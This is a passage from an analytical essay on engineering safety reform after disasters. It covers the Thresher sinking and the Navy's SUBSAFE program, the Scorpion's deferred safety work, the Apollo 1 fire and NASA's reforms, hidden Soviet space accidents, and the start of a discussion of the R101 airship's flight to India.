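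The Navy has not settled on one explanation for the sinking. NAVSEA still blamed uncontrolled flooding in 2023. But Cox (2018), then director of the Navy's history office, says in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that the sequence of events is still in dispute, and he sets out the acoustic objection to the flooding explanation. The court of inquiry warned that people might come to accept its conjectures as fact.

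In both accounts the submarine sank because it lost propulsion and could not blow its ballast tanks. The Navy already had a partial remedy for the loss of propulsion. A reactor stays hot after it shuts down, and Rickover testified that this heat could make enough steam to drive the submarine to the surface. He had authorized a procedure for this on the submarine USS George Washington, but not on the Thresher. The Navy approved it for all nuclear submarines after the Thresher sank.

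This helps explain how the Navy could set up SUBSAFE within two months. It already had the ultrasonic test and the steam procedure, and it needed a reason to insist on them. Other measures were new, and Callaghan believes the Navy would never have developed its emergency ballast system if the Thresher had not sunk.

He also argues that the Navy reformed more because it could not find the cause. If investigators had identified a single broken part, the Navy might have replaced that part everywhere and left the other faults alone. Instead it reviewed design, construction, maintenance and training together. Investigators did find the cause of the Comet crashes, and the main rule that followed was about fatigue tests.

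### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy first kept its submarines out of deep water. In December 1963 it issued certification rules and began work on more than 80 submarines. Shipyards inspected and replaced pipe joints, fitted valves that crews could close quickly, and installed an emergency system that sent air to the ballast tanks by a shorter, wider route.

SUBSAFE deliberately covers only flooding and recovery from it, while other programs deal with fires, weapons and reactors. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy does not let SUBSAFE expand beyond this purpose, and that even mission success is only a side benefit. The narrow focus makes the rules easier to enforce, but a SUBSAFE-certified submarine could still suffer a fatal fire or a torpedo explosion.

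Engineers first decide which structures, systems and parts matter for that purpose. These make up the certification boundary, which the Navy records in a set of diagrams for each submarine. The boundary includes seawater pipes, for example, but not bunks. Everyone who works on a submarine has to know whether a job involves anything inside the boundary.

For work inside the boundary, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", which means records such as welding forms, test results and proof of where the metal came from, with the signature of the person who did the work. Without these records the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. The rule addresses a problem that the Court of Inquiry faced. Portsmouth's records of pressure tests were so poor that the court struggled to work out which of the Thresher's joints the yard had tested.

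When a submarine is ready for sea trials, its program manager presents the evidence to a senior official. Representatives of the technical and safety offices attend, and any of them can stop the process until someone resolves their concern. After the trials, the Navy reviews the submarine again before allowing unrestricted operations.

A repair could easily undo all this, so the Navy also controls what happens after certification. Under a process called re-entry control, nobody may open a certified system without paperwork that identifies the job and the standard it must meet. The people who authorize, do and test the work all sign their names. Separately, inspectors check for wear and corrosion at fixed intervals.

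Auditors then check whether people are following the rules. In one kind of audit, they compare a sample of a particular submarine's records with the equipment installed on it. In the other, they examine an organization, which may be a shipyard, a contractor or NAVSEA's own headquarters.

The last element is a division of power among three offices. The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule but can't waive a technical standard to save time. The safety office manages SUBSAFE and audits the work. This division is meant to prevent decisions like the one in 1962, when the people responsible for finishing the Thresher's overhaul helped decide that its joints needed no more tests. But the Navy did not make the safety office independent until September 1985, so the system Sullivan described was stronger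 than the one the Navy first set up after the Thresher's loss.

Although the safety program worked, these changes made submarines more expensive, so the Navy could afford fewer of them in its race with the Soviet Union. Callaghan wrote in 1987 that the Soviet submarine force was about three times as large as the American one, though it had suffered more losses and serious accidents. He thought a long war might make the Navy's choice of fewer, safer submarines look like a mistake.

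### Sixteen losses, then one

The usual evidence that SUBSAFE works is a comparison that both Sullivan and NAVSEA make. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more in the 63 years since. It has lost one, the Scorpion, which it had not certified under the program.

Luck can't explain a difference that large, but changes other than SUBSAFE can explain much of it. Early submarines were dangerous in ways that the Navy had dealt with long before 1963. USS F-4 sank near Hawaii in 1915 after acid leaked from its battery and caused the hull to fail. Other submarines of that period had gasoline engines that exploded. Many losses also had causes that SUBSAFE does not address. A steamer sank USS S-51 in a collision in 1925, and several submarines ran aground during the Second World War.

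The total also depends on what counts as a loss. Cox notes that some submarines sank before the Navy commissioned them or after it retired them, and that it raised others and put them back into service. The count of one loss since 1963 likewise excludes two submarines. In May 1969 USS Guitarro sank beside a pier before shipbuilders had finished it, and the Navy later raised and commissioned it. That September USS Chopper lost electrical power and plunged almost vertically until its bow was more than 1,000 feet down, far below its test depth of 400 feet. It returned, but the strain had damaged the hull so badly that the Navy retired it within days.

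A fairer comparison would start after the Second World War. Cox's list includes three commissioned submarines that sank by accident between then and SUBSAFE. USS Cochino caught fire and suffered battery explosions in 1949, USS Stickleback collided with a warship in 1958, and the Thresher sank in 1963. The choice of starting point and type of accident changes the result a great deal:

| Losses used as the baseline | Number before SUBSAFE | Number this rate implies since 1963 | Actual number since 1963 |
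|---|---|---|---|
| Navy's count of noncombat losses from 1915 | 16 in 48 years | 21 | 1 |
| Commissioned submarines lost by accident after the Second World War | 3 in about 18 years | 10 or 11 | 1 |
| Only those that flooded or could not surface after a failure on board | 1 in about 18 years | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1, depending on what sank the Scorpion |

The middle row still suggests a big improvement, though SUBSAFE may not have caused it. The last row comes closest to measuring what SUBSAFE is for, and it is much less impressive. Had the earlier loss rate in that row continued, the Navy would have had a roughly 14 percent chance of losing no more than one submarine. That rate is also based on a single accident, the one that led the Navy to create the program, so it probably exaggerates the earlier danger. None of the rows adjusts for changes in fleet size or time at sea.

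SUBSAFE probably made submarines safer, because it dealt with faults that investigators had found, such as untested joints and a ballast system that froze. The loss figures alone can't show how much safer. NAVSEA notes that the investigators of the Columbia space shuttle disaster named SUBSAFE as one of three programs that could be models for NASA, but that is evidence of its reputation more than of its effect.

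### The Scorpion and the deferred work

The Scorpion, an older attack submarine, was already in a Charleston shipyard for a full overhaul when the Navy created SUBSAFE. The yard had nearly finished when it received the new requirements. Workers inspected the hull and replaced many welds, but they did not have permission to install the new emergency shutoff valves. They built an interim emergency ballast system, but the Navy judged it unsuitable and had them disconnect it. The Navy put off the valves and the ballast system until the next overhaul, in 1967, and meanwhile limited the submarine to a depth of 500 feet instead of 700. This history comes from *Submiss* (Bradley 1999), an article that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, for whom Bradley worked, placed in the Congressional Record.

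By the time that overhaul came due, the Navy had spent more than $500 million on SUBSAFE and expected to need at least $200 million more. The average submarine was spending about 40 percent of its time in overhaul, while the United States was fighting in Vietnam and the Soviet navy was expanding. In March 1966 the commander of the Scorpion's squadron wrote that the long overhauls were a source of "acute political embarrassment" and that the Scorpion's next one would set a record.

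That summer the Navy's top officer, Admiral David McDonald, approved a trial of shorter, cheaper and more frequent overhauls, with the Scorpion as one of two test cases. According to an internal report, the Navy deferred SUBSAFE work because it wanted submarines to spend less time in the yards and wanted the yards free to build new ones. McDonald's successor, Thomas Moorer, told a congressman in 1967 that "urgent operational commitments" sometimes required such delays. In those cases the Navy would do a minimum of safety work and certify the submarine only for shallower water.

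The Scorpion's overhaul lasted from February to October 1967 and cost $3.2 million. Refueling and altering the reactor took $2.3 million of that, which left only about $1 million for everything else. Bradley calls it the cheapest submarine overhaul in the Navy's history and says that a standard one took almost two years and cost more than $20 million. That contrast is somewhat misleading, because the Scorpion's full overhaul in Charleston had cost only $3.7 million, according to the notes to a version of his article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Labor is a better comparison, and it still shows a serious cut. The 1967 overhaul took 23,000 days of work, a little over half the 40,000 spent on the Skipjack, which received the full SUBSAFE package.

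In February 1968 the Scorpion left for the Mediterranean as a last-minute replacement for a submarine that had been in an accident. It had 109 unfilled work orders during the deployment and still lacked a working emergency ballast system and the new shutoff valves. The Navy had restricted it to a depth of 300 feet because of leaking valves. In March its captain, Francis Slattery, drafted an urgent request for repairs and warned that another year's delay could seriously harm the submarine's readiness. An April 5 memorandum shows that the Navy did not expect to fully certify the submarine until 1974.

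The Scorpion sank on its way home on May 22, 1968, about 400 miles southwest of the Azores, killing all 99 men aboard. Searchers found the wreck that October under more than 11,000 feet of water, but investigators have never agreed on why the submarine sank.

Several theories have had serious support. John Craven, who led a group of technical advisers, thought that one of the submarine's own torpedoes had exploded. A later team of structural experts saw no sign of a torpedo explosion and considered a battery explosion most likely. Vice Admiral Arnold Schade, who commanded the Atlantic submarine fleet, suspected flooding through the trash ejector. Cox puts the likelihood of a Soviet attack at about zero.

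Bradley favors the trash unit as the cause. It had caused flooding before, and one of the unfilled work orders was for a new latch for it. He thinks water from the unit could have reached the battery and caused an explosion or released poisonous gas, and that the submarine lacked the equipment to recover. In his view, the Navy had not learned the lesson of the Thresher, and competition with the Soviets and the war in Vietnam had led it to defer work that could not safely wait.

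The Navy has always rejected this. Its Court of Inquiry concluded that the lack of full SUBSAFE work had nothing to do with the loss, and rated the Scorpion's ability to recover from flooding as excellent. The squadron commander testified that the remaining ballast systems were more than adequate for the shallow depths to which the Navy had limited the submarine. In 2003 Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated.

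Sullivan's statement is hard to reconcile with NAVSEA's position in 2023 that the Scorpion sank for unknown reasons. If the cause is unknown, nobody can be confident that better valves and a working emergency system would have made no difference. Bradley's explanation also has a weakness, because the structural experts found no photographic evidence of massive flooding, although they thought even a minor flood could have started the chain of events. If a torpedo exploded, the missing equipment might well have been irrelevant.

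The deferral is much better documented than its effect. Within about three years of creating SUBSAFE, the Navy was postponing parts of it because they kept too many submarines out of service during a race. Its leaders reduced the submarine's permitted depth in return, so they did not regard the deferral as abandoning safety. The depth limit was a reasonable precaution against another accident like the Thresher's, but a torpedo or a flood near the surface could still sink the submarine. After the loss, the Navy quietly dropped the shorter overhauls. NAVSEA later told the Houston Chronicle that it had no record of such a program.

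### Complacency in the 1980s

The United States has not lost a nuclear submarine since the Scorpion, but that success led to concern about whether people were still following SUBSAFE with enough discipline. In 1984 NAVSEA ordered a thorough evaluation of the program. Auditors found discrepancies in work inside the certification boundary, and several SUBSAFE components failed. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed senior experts to review the whole program, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their review more urgent.

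The reviews found what Sullivan called "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The Court of Inquiry had criticized Portsmouth's managers in 1963 for treating specifications the same way. Within about 20 years, the attitude that SUBSAFE was supposed to eliminate had returned inside the program.

This time the Navy found the problem before another submarine sank, because it had people whose job was to look for it. It also tries to keep the memory of the Thresher alive. By 2003, NAVSEA's mandatory annual training included a video about the loss and a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. While the recording played, instructors reminded the staff that people had been dying during the collapse.

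## The Apollo 1 fire and the race to the Moon

NASA was also racing the Soviet Union, to land astronauts on the Moon before the end of the 1960s. In January 1967 its schedule still listed a possible landing before the end of 1968. The first Apollo crew, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, expected to orbit the Earth in late February. On January 27 they were rehearsing the countdown in their spacecraft on the launch pad in Florida, with no fuel in the rocket, when a fire broke out in the cabin and killed all three.

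### A cabin full of oxygen

In space, Apollo astronauts would breathe pure oxygen at 5 psi. Air at sea level has a pressure of 14.7 psi, but only about a fifth of it is oxygen, so a crew can breathe pure oxygen at a much lower pressure. Designers liked this arrangement because a cabin that holds less pressure can be much lighter and leaks less, and because one gas is simpler to manage than two (Campbell, 2017, *The Apollo 1 Fire*). George Low, who took over the Apollo spacecraft program after the fire, wrote in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that things burn in oxygen at 5 psi much as they do in ordinary air.

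On the launch pad, however, engineers raised the cabin pressure slightly above that of the outside air to check for leaks. They used pure oxygen for this as well, at 16.7 psi. The cabin then held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air, with no nitrogen to slow a fire. Low wrote that under those conditions most nonmetallic materials burn explosively and even steel can catch fire.

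The cabin contained a lot of flammable material, including Velcro, plastic netting, paper checklists and the spacesuits. After moisture disabled electronics on a Mercury flight, Apollo's engineers coated electrical connections with a rubbery insulator, which turned out to burn in oxygen. Power cables ran throughout the cabin, and their Teflon insulation resisted fire but wore through easily. The coolant pipes had a history of leaks, and spilled coolant left a residue that could burn and conduct electricity.

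The crew could not get out quickly because the inner hatch opened inward and cabin pressure held it shut. Opening it took at least 90 seconds even in good conditions. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch like those on its earlier spacecraft, but decided that the risk of one opening by accident in space outweighed the benefit. Campbell links this decision to Grissom's Mercury flight, on which the hatch had failed.

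At 6:31 p.m. one of the astronauts reported a fire. The heat raised the pressure until the cabin burst about 15 seconds later, and the last transmission ended two or three seconds after that. Rescuers took nearly five minutes to remove the hatches, by which time the crew had died of asphyxia. Nobody had asked firefighters or doctors to stand by. Firefighters took almost nine minutes to arrive and the first doctor about twelve, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

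### The warnings

People had warned NASA about oxygen fires, and about the company that built the spacecraft, North American Aviation. The main warnings appear in Campbell's article and in two histories of the program, *Moonport* and *Chariots for Apollo*:

| Date | Warning | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Fire in a pure-oxygen chamber at Brooks Air Force Base, Texas | Two men testing the Gemini spacesuit narrowly escaped |
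| 1964 | Emmanuel Roth's study for NASA | Most fabrics, even supposedly flameproof ones, would burn violently in pure oxygen |
| July–August 1964 | Journal article by Frank Hendel, a North American scientist | The fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad" |
| 1964, 1965 and 1966 | Fires at the Airesearch plant in Torrance, California | Oxygen-rich test equipment |
| December 19, 1965 | Review of North American by Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director | Late deliveries, rising costs and poor workmanship |
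| February 1966 | Book review by Ronald Newswald | The first casualty in space would probably "occur on the ground" |
| September 30, 1966 | Letter from Hilliard Paige of General Electric to Joseph Shea, who ran the spacecraft program | Fires in spacecraft on the ground |
| January 4, 1967 | Memo from Charles Berry, NASA's medical director in Houston | Hazardous materials were harder to keep out of Apollo than out of earlier spacecraft |

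The warnings in this table were less alike than they look. The most famous one, the Phillips review, took place because North American kept missing deadlines, not because of concerns about fire. Phillips took a team to the company in late 1965. In *Phillips Report*, Phillips (1965) told the company's president that he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance". His team criticized the company's inspections and workmanship, but it also wanted the work done faster, more cheaply and with fewer people. NASA later testified that the problems he found had nothing to do with the fire. Two senators pointed out that this was hard to prove, because Grissom's spacecraft had been on the production line during the review and nobody ever found what ignited the fire.

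Hendel and Paige came much closer, because both identified fire on the ground as the danger. Hendel worked for the company that was building the cabin.

### Why NASA went ahead with the test

Shea replied to Paige's letter on December 5, 1966, and enclosed a description of NASA's program for controlling nonmetallic materials, which had already produced some results. Floyd Thompson, who led the investigation, told the U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident* hearings that inspectors at the factory had removed a substantial amount of material that was too close to possible sources of ignition. More material had probably gone into the cabin since then, and another inspection was due within a day or so of the fire. Inspecting the cabin was a sensible precaution, but NASA had timed the inspection to protect the flight, and the fire broke out during a rehearsal.

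Most of NASA's work on fire had the same gap. The astronaut Frank Borman, a member of Thompson's board, had studied fires in orbit before his Gemini flight. In orbit, a crew in spacesuits could put out a fire by letting the oxygen escape. He told the senators, "We did not consider this problem sufficiently for test on the ground." TIME reported that NASA had tested the cabin's materials in oxygen at 5 psi but not at the pressure used on the pad. Campbell found no published studies of pure oxygen above sea-level pressure. But the notes to *Chariots for Apollo* list an August 1966 memo that compares the fire hazard in nearly pure oxygen at 21 psi and at 14.7 psi.

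NASA classified tests as hazardous based on dangers such as rocket propellants in the spacecraft. It had classified an earlier test of the same spacecraft as hazardous because that test took place in a vacuum chamber. The rehearsal involved no such dangers, so NASA did not classify it as hazardous and nobody had to provide a rescue team.

Borman said that NASA also had more than 3,000 hours of experience testing in pure oxygen, and the Senate committee concluded that these years of success had bred "overconfidence and complacency". Cabins and pipe joints that survived earlier tests had similarly reassured De Havilland and the Navy. But engineers could infer from 3,000 hours without a fire in a spacecraft only that fires seldom started, not how bad one would be.

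That distinction mattered because NASA had relied almost entirely on preventing ignition. A fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen, and the committee reported that officials believed they had eliminated every source of a spark. That belief influenced their decisions to omit a quick-opening hatch and a built-in fire extinguishing system, which left the crew with very little protection if a spark did occur. Both safeguards had drawbacks. For example, the best extinguishing agent the designers had tested for the cabin could give off a gas that might kill the crew.

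The race's contribution is less clear. Low blamed "the rush to prepare Apollo for flight" for the loose control of changes to the spacecraft. North American had delivered it with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and engineers issued another 623 afterward. The evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revised procedures. Thompson's board thought this late revision had not contributed to the accident.

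But NASA was willing to delay a launch for a hazard it recognized. When engineers found five drops of leaked coolant they could not explain, they sent the whole environmental control unit back to its maker and postponed the launch.

The most telling evidence that the schedule had prevented some improvements came from James Webb, the head of NASA. In November 1967 he told the Senate committee that some changes in the new design used knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire, but could not have applied "without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of combustible material as an example, but did not make clear whether NASA had that knowledge before the fire. The schedule does not explain why so many people failed to see that the test was dangerous, since calling out a fire crew for an evening would hardly have delayed the Moon landing.

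### An investigation without a culprit

NASA ran its own investigation of the fire. Six of the eight members of Thompson's board worked for the agency, so reporters doubted that the public would ever learn the full story. Webb argued that only people who knew Apollo could investigate it properly, and the board's harsh findings persuaded the Senate committee that the board had been objective. But the board examined management much less thoroughly. Thompson said it had started with the accident and worked outward, and had looked at managers only where the evidence led to them.

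About 1,500 people supported the board and its 21 specialist panels. Technicians took the burned spacecraft apart piece by piece and dismantled a nearly identical one for comparison. In the burned cabin, they found a wrench socket left among the wires.

Engineers in Houston then built a full-scale model of the cabin, arranged similar combustible materials inside it and lit them with a hot wire. Their first attempt did not match the real arrangement well enough, but the second closely reproduced the real fire's duration and pressure. Thompson considered this method one of the main gains from the investigation. Until then, engineers had mostly judged materials by burning small samples, which could be misleading because a cloth's weave, loose edges and distance from the next piece all affect how a fire spreads.

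The board never identified the source of ignition. NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board to the Administrator* (1967) gives an electric arc near the floor, beside the environmental control unit, as the most probable cause. Power had failed briefly about ten seconds before the first report of fire. One possible source was a cable that ran under the sharp edge of a small metal door, but the fire had destroyed both the cable and the edge.

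Instead of a single cause, the board listed six conditions that had led to the disaster:

1. A sealed cabin, pressurized with oxygen.
2. Combustible materials throughout the cabin.
3. Vulnerable wiring that carried the spacecraft's power.
4. Vulnerable plumbing that carried a combustible and corrosive coolant.
5. Inadequate means for the crew to escape.
6. Inadequate arrangements for rescue or medical help.

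The board concluded that the Apollo team had concentrated on the difficult problems of space travel and neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety".

Low thought that not knowing the cause "only made matters worse", because it meant that several parts of the spacecraft were probably at fault. Callaghan similarly argues that the Navy reformed more broadly after losing the Thresher because it could not blame one broken part. If the board had proved that the cable under the door started the fire, NASA would surely still have changed the hatch and the oxygen, but it might have been less willing to review all the wiring, plumbing and paperwork.

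### What NASA changed

NASA and North American replaced the pure oxygen used in the cabin on the ground with a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen, then gradually replaced the nitrogen with oxygen after launch. In space the crew still breathed pure oxygen at 5 psi, because the spacecraft's light structure depended on the low pressure. Using a mixture in space would also have added other dangers, such as decompression sickness if the cabin lost pressure quickly.

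Engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on over 500 materials. They replaced nylon cloth with glass fiber, Teflon and a new fireproof fabric called Beta fiber. The Senate committee considered strict control of combustible material the most important improvement after the fire. Engineers also replaced the two old hatches with a single, heavier one that opened outward in five seconds, whatever the pressure inside.

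Low also tightened control over changes. The board had not been able to determine exactly what was in the spacecraft when it burned. From June 1967, every proposed change had to go before a group of senior officials who met each Friday, and Low made the final decision.

NASA set up a flight safety office, independent of the office that ran the flights, to review design, manufacturing and testing. Congress ordered the agency to appoint an outside panel of safety advisers. Every test in pure oxygen now counted as hazardous, and the launch pad had to have firefighting equipment and trained rescuers.

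Some senior people lost their jobs. Low replaced Shea in Houston, and William Bergen replaced Harrison Storms as head of North American's spacecraft division. A writer in Invention & Technology argued that neither Shea nor Storms was simply a scapegoat, and that NASA probably thought both were too close to the situation to make the necessary changes.

NASA did not remove every hazard it found. Late in 1967, officials discovered that about 23 meters of cable in the first spacecraft due to carry a crew might be flammable. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, they left most of it in place because replacing it might damage other wiring. This followed the Thompson board's principle that measures against fire should not create other serious risks. NASA had used similar reasoning to choose the old hatch, but this time it had better evidence about how fires spread.

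### The price of the delay

According to *Chariots for Apollo*, George Mueller, who headed NASA's human spaceflight programs, told Congress in March 1969 that the fire had delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months. He estimated its direct cost at $410 million, mostly for changes to the spacecraft.

Other accounts of the delay differ, partly because they count from different dates. Low wrote that 21 months passed between the fire and the next time Apollo was ready to fly. Apollo 7, the first crewed flight, launched on October 11, 1968, about 20 and a half months after the fire. Grissom's crew had been due to launch on February 21, 1967, so the first crewed flight was delayed by a little under 20 months. Mueller's figure is still nearly two months shorter than that. He may have repeated an old estimate, since his figure matches the Senate report's January 1968 forecast of 17 or 18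 months. He may also have assumed that the first flight would have slipped a little anyway.

The Senate committee gave a higher figure, reporting that NASA's estimate for the whole Apollo program had risen by $472 million, from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion, largely because the launches would be spread over a longer period. By either figure, the fire added about 2 percent to the program's cost.

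A delay this long could cause a company like de Havilland to lose its market, but NASA had one customer, the US government, which wanted it to continue. The Senate committee defended the 1969 target as a management tool but said safety must come first, even at the expense of target dates. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that landing in the next decade would be "in no way" a political or technical disaster.

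### How much of this needed a fire?

North American had already started on some of the reforms. Grissom's spacecraft was an early version called Block I. When it burned, North American was well into building Block II, which corrected many of Block I's faults. The company's president testified in *Apollo Accident* that workers were already assembling Block II wiring on three-dimensional frames, one of the practices Thompson's board recommended.

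Astronauts had asked for a new hatch before the fire, mainly to make spacewalks easier. It was one of 45 improvements to Block I that they requested. The company acted on 39 and put off the other six until later spacecraft, and the hatch was the only major change among those six. NASA would therefore probably have had a better hatch within a year or two even without the fire, though perhaps not one that opened in five seconds.

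By contrast, there is little sign that before January 1967 NASA planned the measures against fire itself, which included changing the atmosphere on the pad, treating oxygen tests as hazardous and burning a full-scale cabin. Thompson said that before the fire, his board would not have recommended burning models. He also told senators that NASA could have assembled as many people for an earlier review "if the need had been identified". The three deaths made the need clear and gave the investigation first claim on the agency's staff. Brooke and Percy worried that without the disaster, important faults in management and quality control might never have come to light.

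So the fire probably caused most of the fire safety reform, and hastened other improvements that were already on the way. The reforms' contribution to Apollo's later success is harder to judge. Campbell credits a new culture of perfectionism at NASA and its contractors. But the delay also gave other parts of the program time to catch up. The lunar module was behind schedule and had an unstable engine, and the Saturn V rocket, the guidance computers and the simulators all needed more work. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, less than seven months after the earlier target of the end of 1968. NASA might have spent some of the 20 months it lost to the fire waiting for the lunar module anyway.

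### Disasters on the Soviet side

The Soviet Union had its own disasters in these years and hid most of what it knew about them. On October 24, 1960, a new ballistic missile exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan while people were working around it. The explosion killed dozens of them, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, who had been pressing to launch on schedule. The government announced that he had died in an air crash and kept the explosion secret for almost 30 years. This disaster belonged more to the arms race than to the race for the Moon, but the same engineers and officials often worked on both.

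The second disaster bears directly on Apollo 1. On March 23, 1961, less than three weeks before Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight, the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko was alone in a test chamber for a long experiment. Moon Hoax Debunked's *Valentin Bondarenko* (2017) reports that he cleaned his skin with cotton soaked in alcohol and tossed the cotton away. It landed on an electric heater and set fire to his woolen clothes. The website describes the atmosphere as pure oxygen, while Campbell puts it at 60 percent. Either way, the flames spread very quickly, and he died that night.

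A hospital doctor received him under a false name, according to Discover's *The Enduring Myth of Phantom Cosmonauts*. The defense minister signed a top-secret order to provide for his family. *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1988) points out that no Soviet book or magazine mentioned him until 1986.

In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, Charles considers whether openness about Bondarenko might have saved the Apollo crew. Perhaps NASA would have chosen a mixture of gases, or at least stopped using high-pressure oxygen for leak checks. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader at the time, later regretted not telling NASA privately.

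Knowing about Bondarenko might have helped NASA, because a cosmonaut's death is harder to dismiss than a journal article. But NASA already knew about several oxygen fires in American chambers, and its engineers had explained them away. They could have explained away Bondarenko's too, since no astronaut would have a hot plate and burning cotton in an Apollo cabin. Even the Apollo fire did not prevent more deaths right away. Within days, another fire in a pure-oxygen chamber killed two airmen at Brooks Air Force Base, where two men had narrowly escaped one in 1962.

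News of the Apollo fire reached the Soviet Union at once, so Soviet engineers could study a rival's disaster, which NASA's engineers could not do. Less than three months later, the Soviets launched Vladimir Komarov alone in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a spacecraft meant to regain their lead. It began to tumble on its second day. Komarov failed to line it up for landing on his first attempt and came down one orbit later, but the parachute lines tangled and he died on impact. The fault was unlike anything in the Apollo report. At most, Apollo 1 could have taught Soviet managers to be more suspicious of a new spacecraft, and people rarely take that lesson from a competitor's accident.

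The Soviet government admitted that Komarov had died and mentioned the twisted lines, but it kept the details secret for decades, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Rumors spread, and some still circulate. Because of the secrecy, no Soviet legislature or newspaper could ask why the flight had gone ahead, as Congress and the American press did about Apollo. The secrecy spared the program some embarrassment but did not save it much time. Soviet cosmonauts did not fly again until October 1968, the same month as Apollo 7, so neither side gained a long lead from the other's disaster.

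After Komarov's death, Webb asked whether both countries could have saved lives by sharing their "hopes, aspirations and plans". His own agency had not been fully open with Congress. In February 1967 Senator Walter Mondale asked NASA officials about the Phillips review, and they said they knew of no such report. Webb himself was apparently unaware of it. Committee members later got a copy from an unofficial source. The committee concluded that NASA should have told Congress about North American's problems when it found them, more than a year before the fire. Earlier disclosure might not have exposed the oxygen hazard, but it would have given outsiders a reason to look closely at the spacecraft. By withholding the review, NASA also lost the trust of some of the legislators who decided its budget.

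### How long the reform lasted

NASA flew 11 Apollo crews after the fire and lost none of them in flight, although it nearly lost the crew of Apollo 13 in April 1970. Workers had damaged the insulation on wires inside one of the spacecraft's oxygen tanks during ground tests. On the way to the Moon, the wires started a fire in the tank, and it burst. The cabin reforms had not covered that part of the spacecraft.

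Nineteen years and a day after the Apollo fire, seven astronauts died aboard Challenger. A presidential commission found that NASA had run an extensive safety program during Apollo but had since let it become ineffective. Managers had launched on a cold morning after engineers warned that the seals in the booster rockets might fail. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven more. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that had struck the wing. They also found that safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money, even though NASA had set up its new safety office in 1967 to be independent of the people who ran the flights.

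The working practices introduced by the Apollo reforms therefore lasted less than two decades, although the specific fixes for oxygen and hatches held up well. In a later essay, Oberg, who spent 22 years in Mission Control, argued that people at NASA had forgotten what they once knew. He considered both shuttle accidents predictable. He also objected to calling the Apollo deaths a valuable sacrifice, saying NASA should not have needed them to learn the dangers of oxygen.

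In the early 1990s Oberg and his boss, Gene Kranz, discussed putting a memorial to the Apollo and Challenger crews on a staircase in the control center, where staff would pass it every day. They never built it. NASA instead held ceremonies where people stood in silence for 73 seconds, the time from Challenger's liftoff to its breakup. Oberg and a few others stayed where they were for another two and a half minutes, as long as the crew took to fall to the sea.

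## Programs that were ended by their disasters

People remember the Comet, the Navy's submarines and Apollo as stories of reform partly because all three programs continued after their disasters. A program that closes never produces a redesigned vehicle, so anyone collecting examples of reform after disaster will tend to miss it, a mistake statisticians call selection bias.

Suppose ten programs each have a fatal accident. Four close, and five of the six that continue become much safer. Someone who looks only at those six will think reform follows disaster five times out of six, when it followed half the time. The six may also have had an advantage that helped them both survive and reform, such as a patient government customer. The British airship R101 and the American robotaxi company Cruise are also hand-picked examples, so they can't be used to estimate the true proportion, but they show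 how a program can end and what happens to its lessons.

### Two airships in competition

In 1924 the British government approved a plan to link the Empire by airship. Airships were a reasonable bet. According to *Flight Testing the Titanic* (Gratton, 2015), 239 people had crossed the Atlantic by airship by the end of 1929 without a failed attempt, while 16 of 27 airplane attempts had failed, killing 21 people.

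The government paid for two competing designs. A subsidiary of the arms company Vickers built the R100 to a fairly conventional design for a fixed price. The Air Ministry's own Royal Airship Works at Cardington built the R101 and tried many new ideas on it.

An earlier disaster had influenced both designs. In 1921 the airship R38 broke up over the River Humber, killing its designer, most of its crew and many of the country's airship experts. *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015) explains that the inquiry led to much stricter strength rules, which added weight to the R100 and R101. The rules probably made both airships less likely to break up, but the R101 could not easily carry the extra weight. Its diesel engines, which the ministry wanted because petrol vapor catches fire easily in the tropics, added still more. With their equipment they weighed over 17 tons, while the R100's petrol engines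 weighed under 9.

Designers had hoped the R101 would lift 60 tons of fuel, crew, ballast and cargo. It could lift only 35, and the fuel for the first leg to India weighed 25. Sir John Simon, who led the inquiry into the crash, gave these figures in the Commons in May 1931, after MacDonald's *Statement by the Prime Minister*. To gain lift, engineers at Cardington enlarged the hydrogen bags, which then rubbed against the girders and leaked. In the summer of 1930 they cut the airship in two and inserted a 45-foot section.

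### The flight to India

Lord Thomson, the minister responsible for aviation, promised Parliament in June 1930 that nobody would rush the R101. But he wanted to fly in it to India and back before the end of an imperial conference in London that would discuss air travel. Gratton adds that Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, had privately suggested that Thomson might become the next viceroy of India, which gave him a personal reason to make an impressive arrival there.

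The competition added to the pressure. That summer Cardington's engineers suggested postponing both airships' long flights until 1931. The R100's builders, whose contract required a long flight, replied that their airship was ready, and it flew to Montreal and back in July and August. Nevil Shute Norway, who later became a famous novelist, thought this success left the R101's team to choose between flying to India and admitting defeat. He had worked on the R100, and one of Cardington's senior engineers called his account unreliable. But he criticized his own side too, writing in 1933 that it had not been prudent for either airship to attempt a long flight at that stage.

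The R101's captain, Carmichael Irwin, wanted to test the rebuilt airship for 24 hours, partly at high speed, and then have it fully inspected. The test flight on October 1 lasted just under 17 hours. A faulty oil cooler ruled out a full-speed trial, and nobody carried out the inspection. Cardington's managers wanted to refuel and leave at once, but Irwin won a day's delay so that his crew could prepare and rest.

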